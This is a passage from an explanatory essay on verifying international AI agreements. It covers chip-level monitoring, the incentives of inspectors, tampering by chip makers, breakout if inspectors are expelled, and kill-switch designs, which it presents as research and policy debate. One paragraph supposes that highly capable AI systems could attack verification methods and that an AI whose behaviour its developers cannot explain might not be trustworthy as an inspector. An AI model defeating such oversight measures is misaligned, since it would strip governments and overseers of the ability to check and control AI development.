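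Amodo, the hardware firm building a pilot monitoring system, understood this as a request for verification technology. It says such technology could check, for example, that certain chips are doing only inference, that they are running a model that has passed agreed tests, or that training is following agreed code and data. The firm wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. It would benefit commercially from more spending on such tools.

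The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want this option, but much weaker evidence that verification would work, since its premise is that the tools do not exist yet.

### Objections and replies

Better inspection does not make a government want an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. Neither country signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. Defenders of verification reply that the lack of it is also an obstacle to agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a country may refuse to restrict its own companies unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

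Baker and colleagues add that a severe shock can quickly change what governments will accept, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. If that happened with AI, governments might want an agreement within months, while some of the hardware would still take years. This is a sensible argument for doing the research early, although much of it may never be used.

Another objection is that the people who judge the evidence always have an interest in the result. An official decides which anomaly deserves a visit, and a government decides whether to believe the report. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors could reject a harmless American training run to slow a competitor, and American inspectors could do the same in China. A neutral body like the one the Uppsala group proposes would help, but its findings may not persuade a government that has already decided to act, as happened before the 2003 invasion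 of Iraq. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse harder but also make it easier for a party to protect an ally.

The inspectors' equipment also has to be trustworthy. Shavit warns that a chip maker could help an owner by approving software that secretly turns off the record-keeping. Ansari thinks even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of finished chips one by one, and considers sabotage during design or manufacture more dangerous because it could affect an entire production run. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors examine chip designs and test randomly chosen chips from the factory.

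Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that withstand attacks by highly capable AI systems. AI could also help inspectors, for example by examining confidential records and reporting only whether they show compliance, but both sides would first have to trust it. Nobody has shown how they could trust a system whose behaviour its own developers cannot fully explain.

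The most serious objection to the MIRI draft is that it leaves the chips intact. If a country with a million H100s in declared data centres expelled the inspectors, the chips could in theory perform 10²⁴ operations in 17 minutes at half their peak speed. A training run a hundred times as large as the biggest of 2024 would take about two months. Other countries would know at once that the agreement had collapsed but would have very little time to respond.

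Scher and colleagues recognise this danger, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan limits the risk by concentrating chips in known places, where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. The executive council could also limit yearly chip production so that nobody builds up a large reserve.

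Both measures have drawbacks. A country that expects others to disable its data centres has a reason to hide some chips elsewhere, and an attack on the data centres could start a war. Removing unused chips from their racks and storing them apart from their cables and cooling equipment would be less drastic. This could delay a breakout by days or weeks, but it would not help with chips still serving customers. Those chips would need other safeguards, such as a casing that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, or an internal off-switch that halts it when its licence expires. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had yet built either design or tested it against physical attacks.
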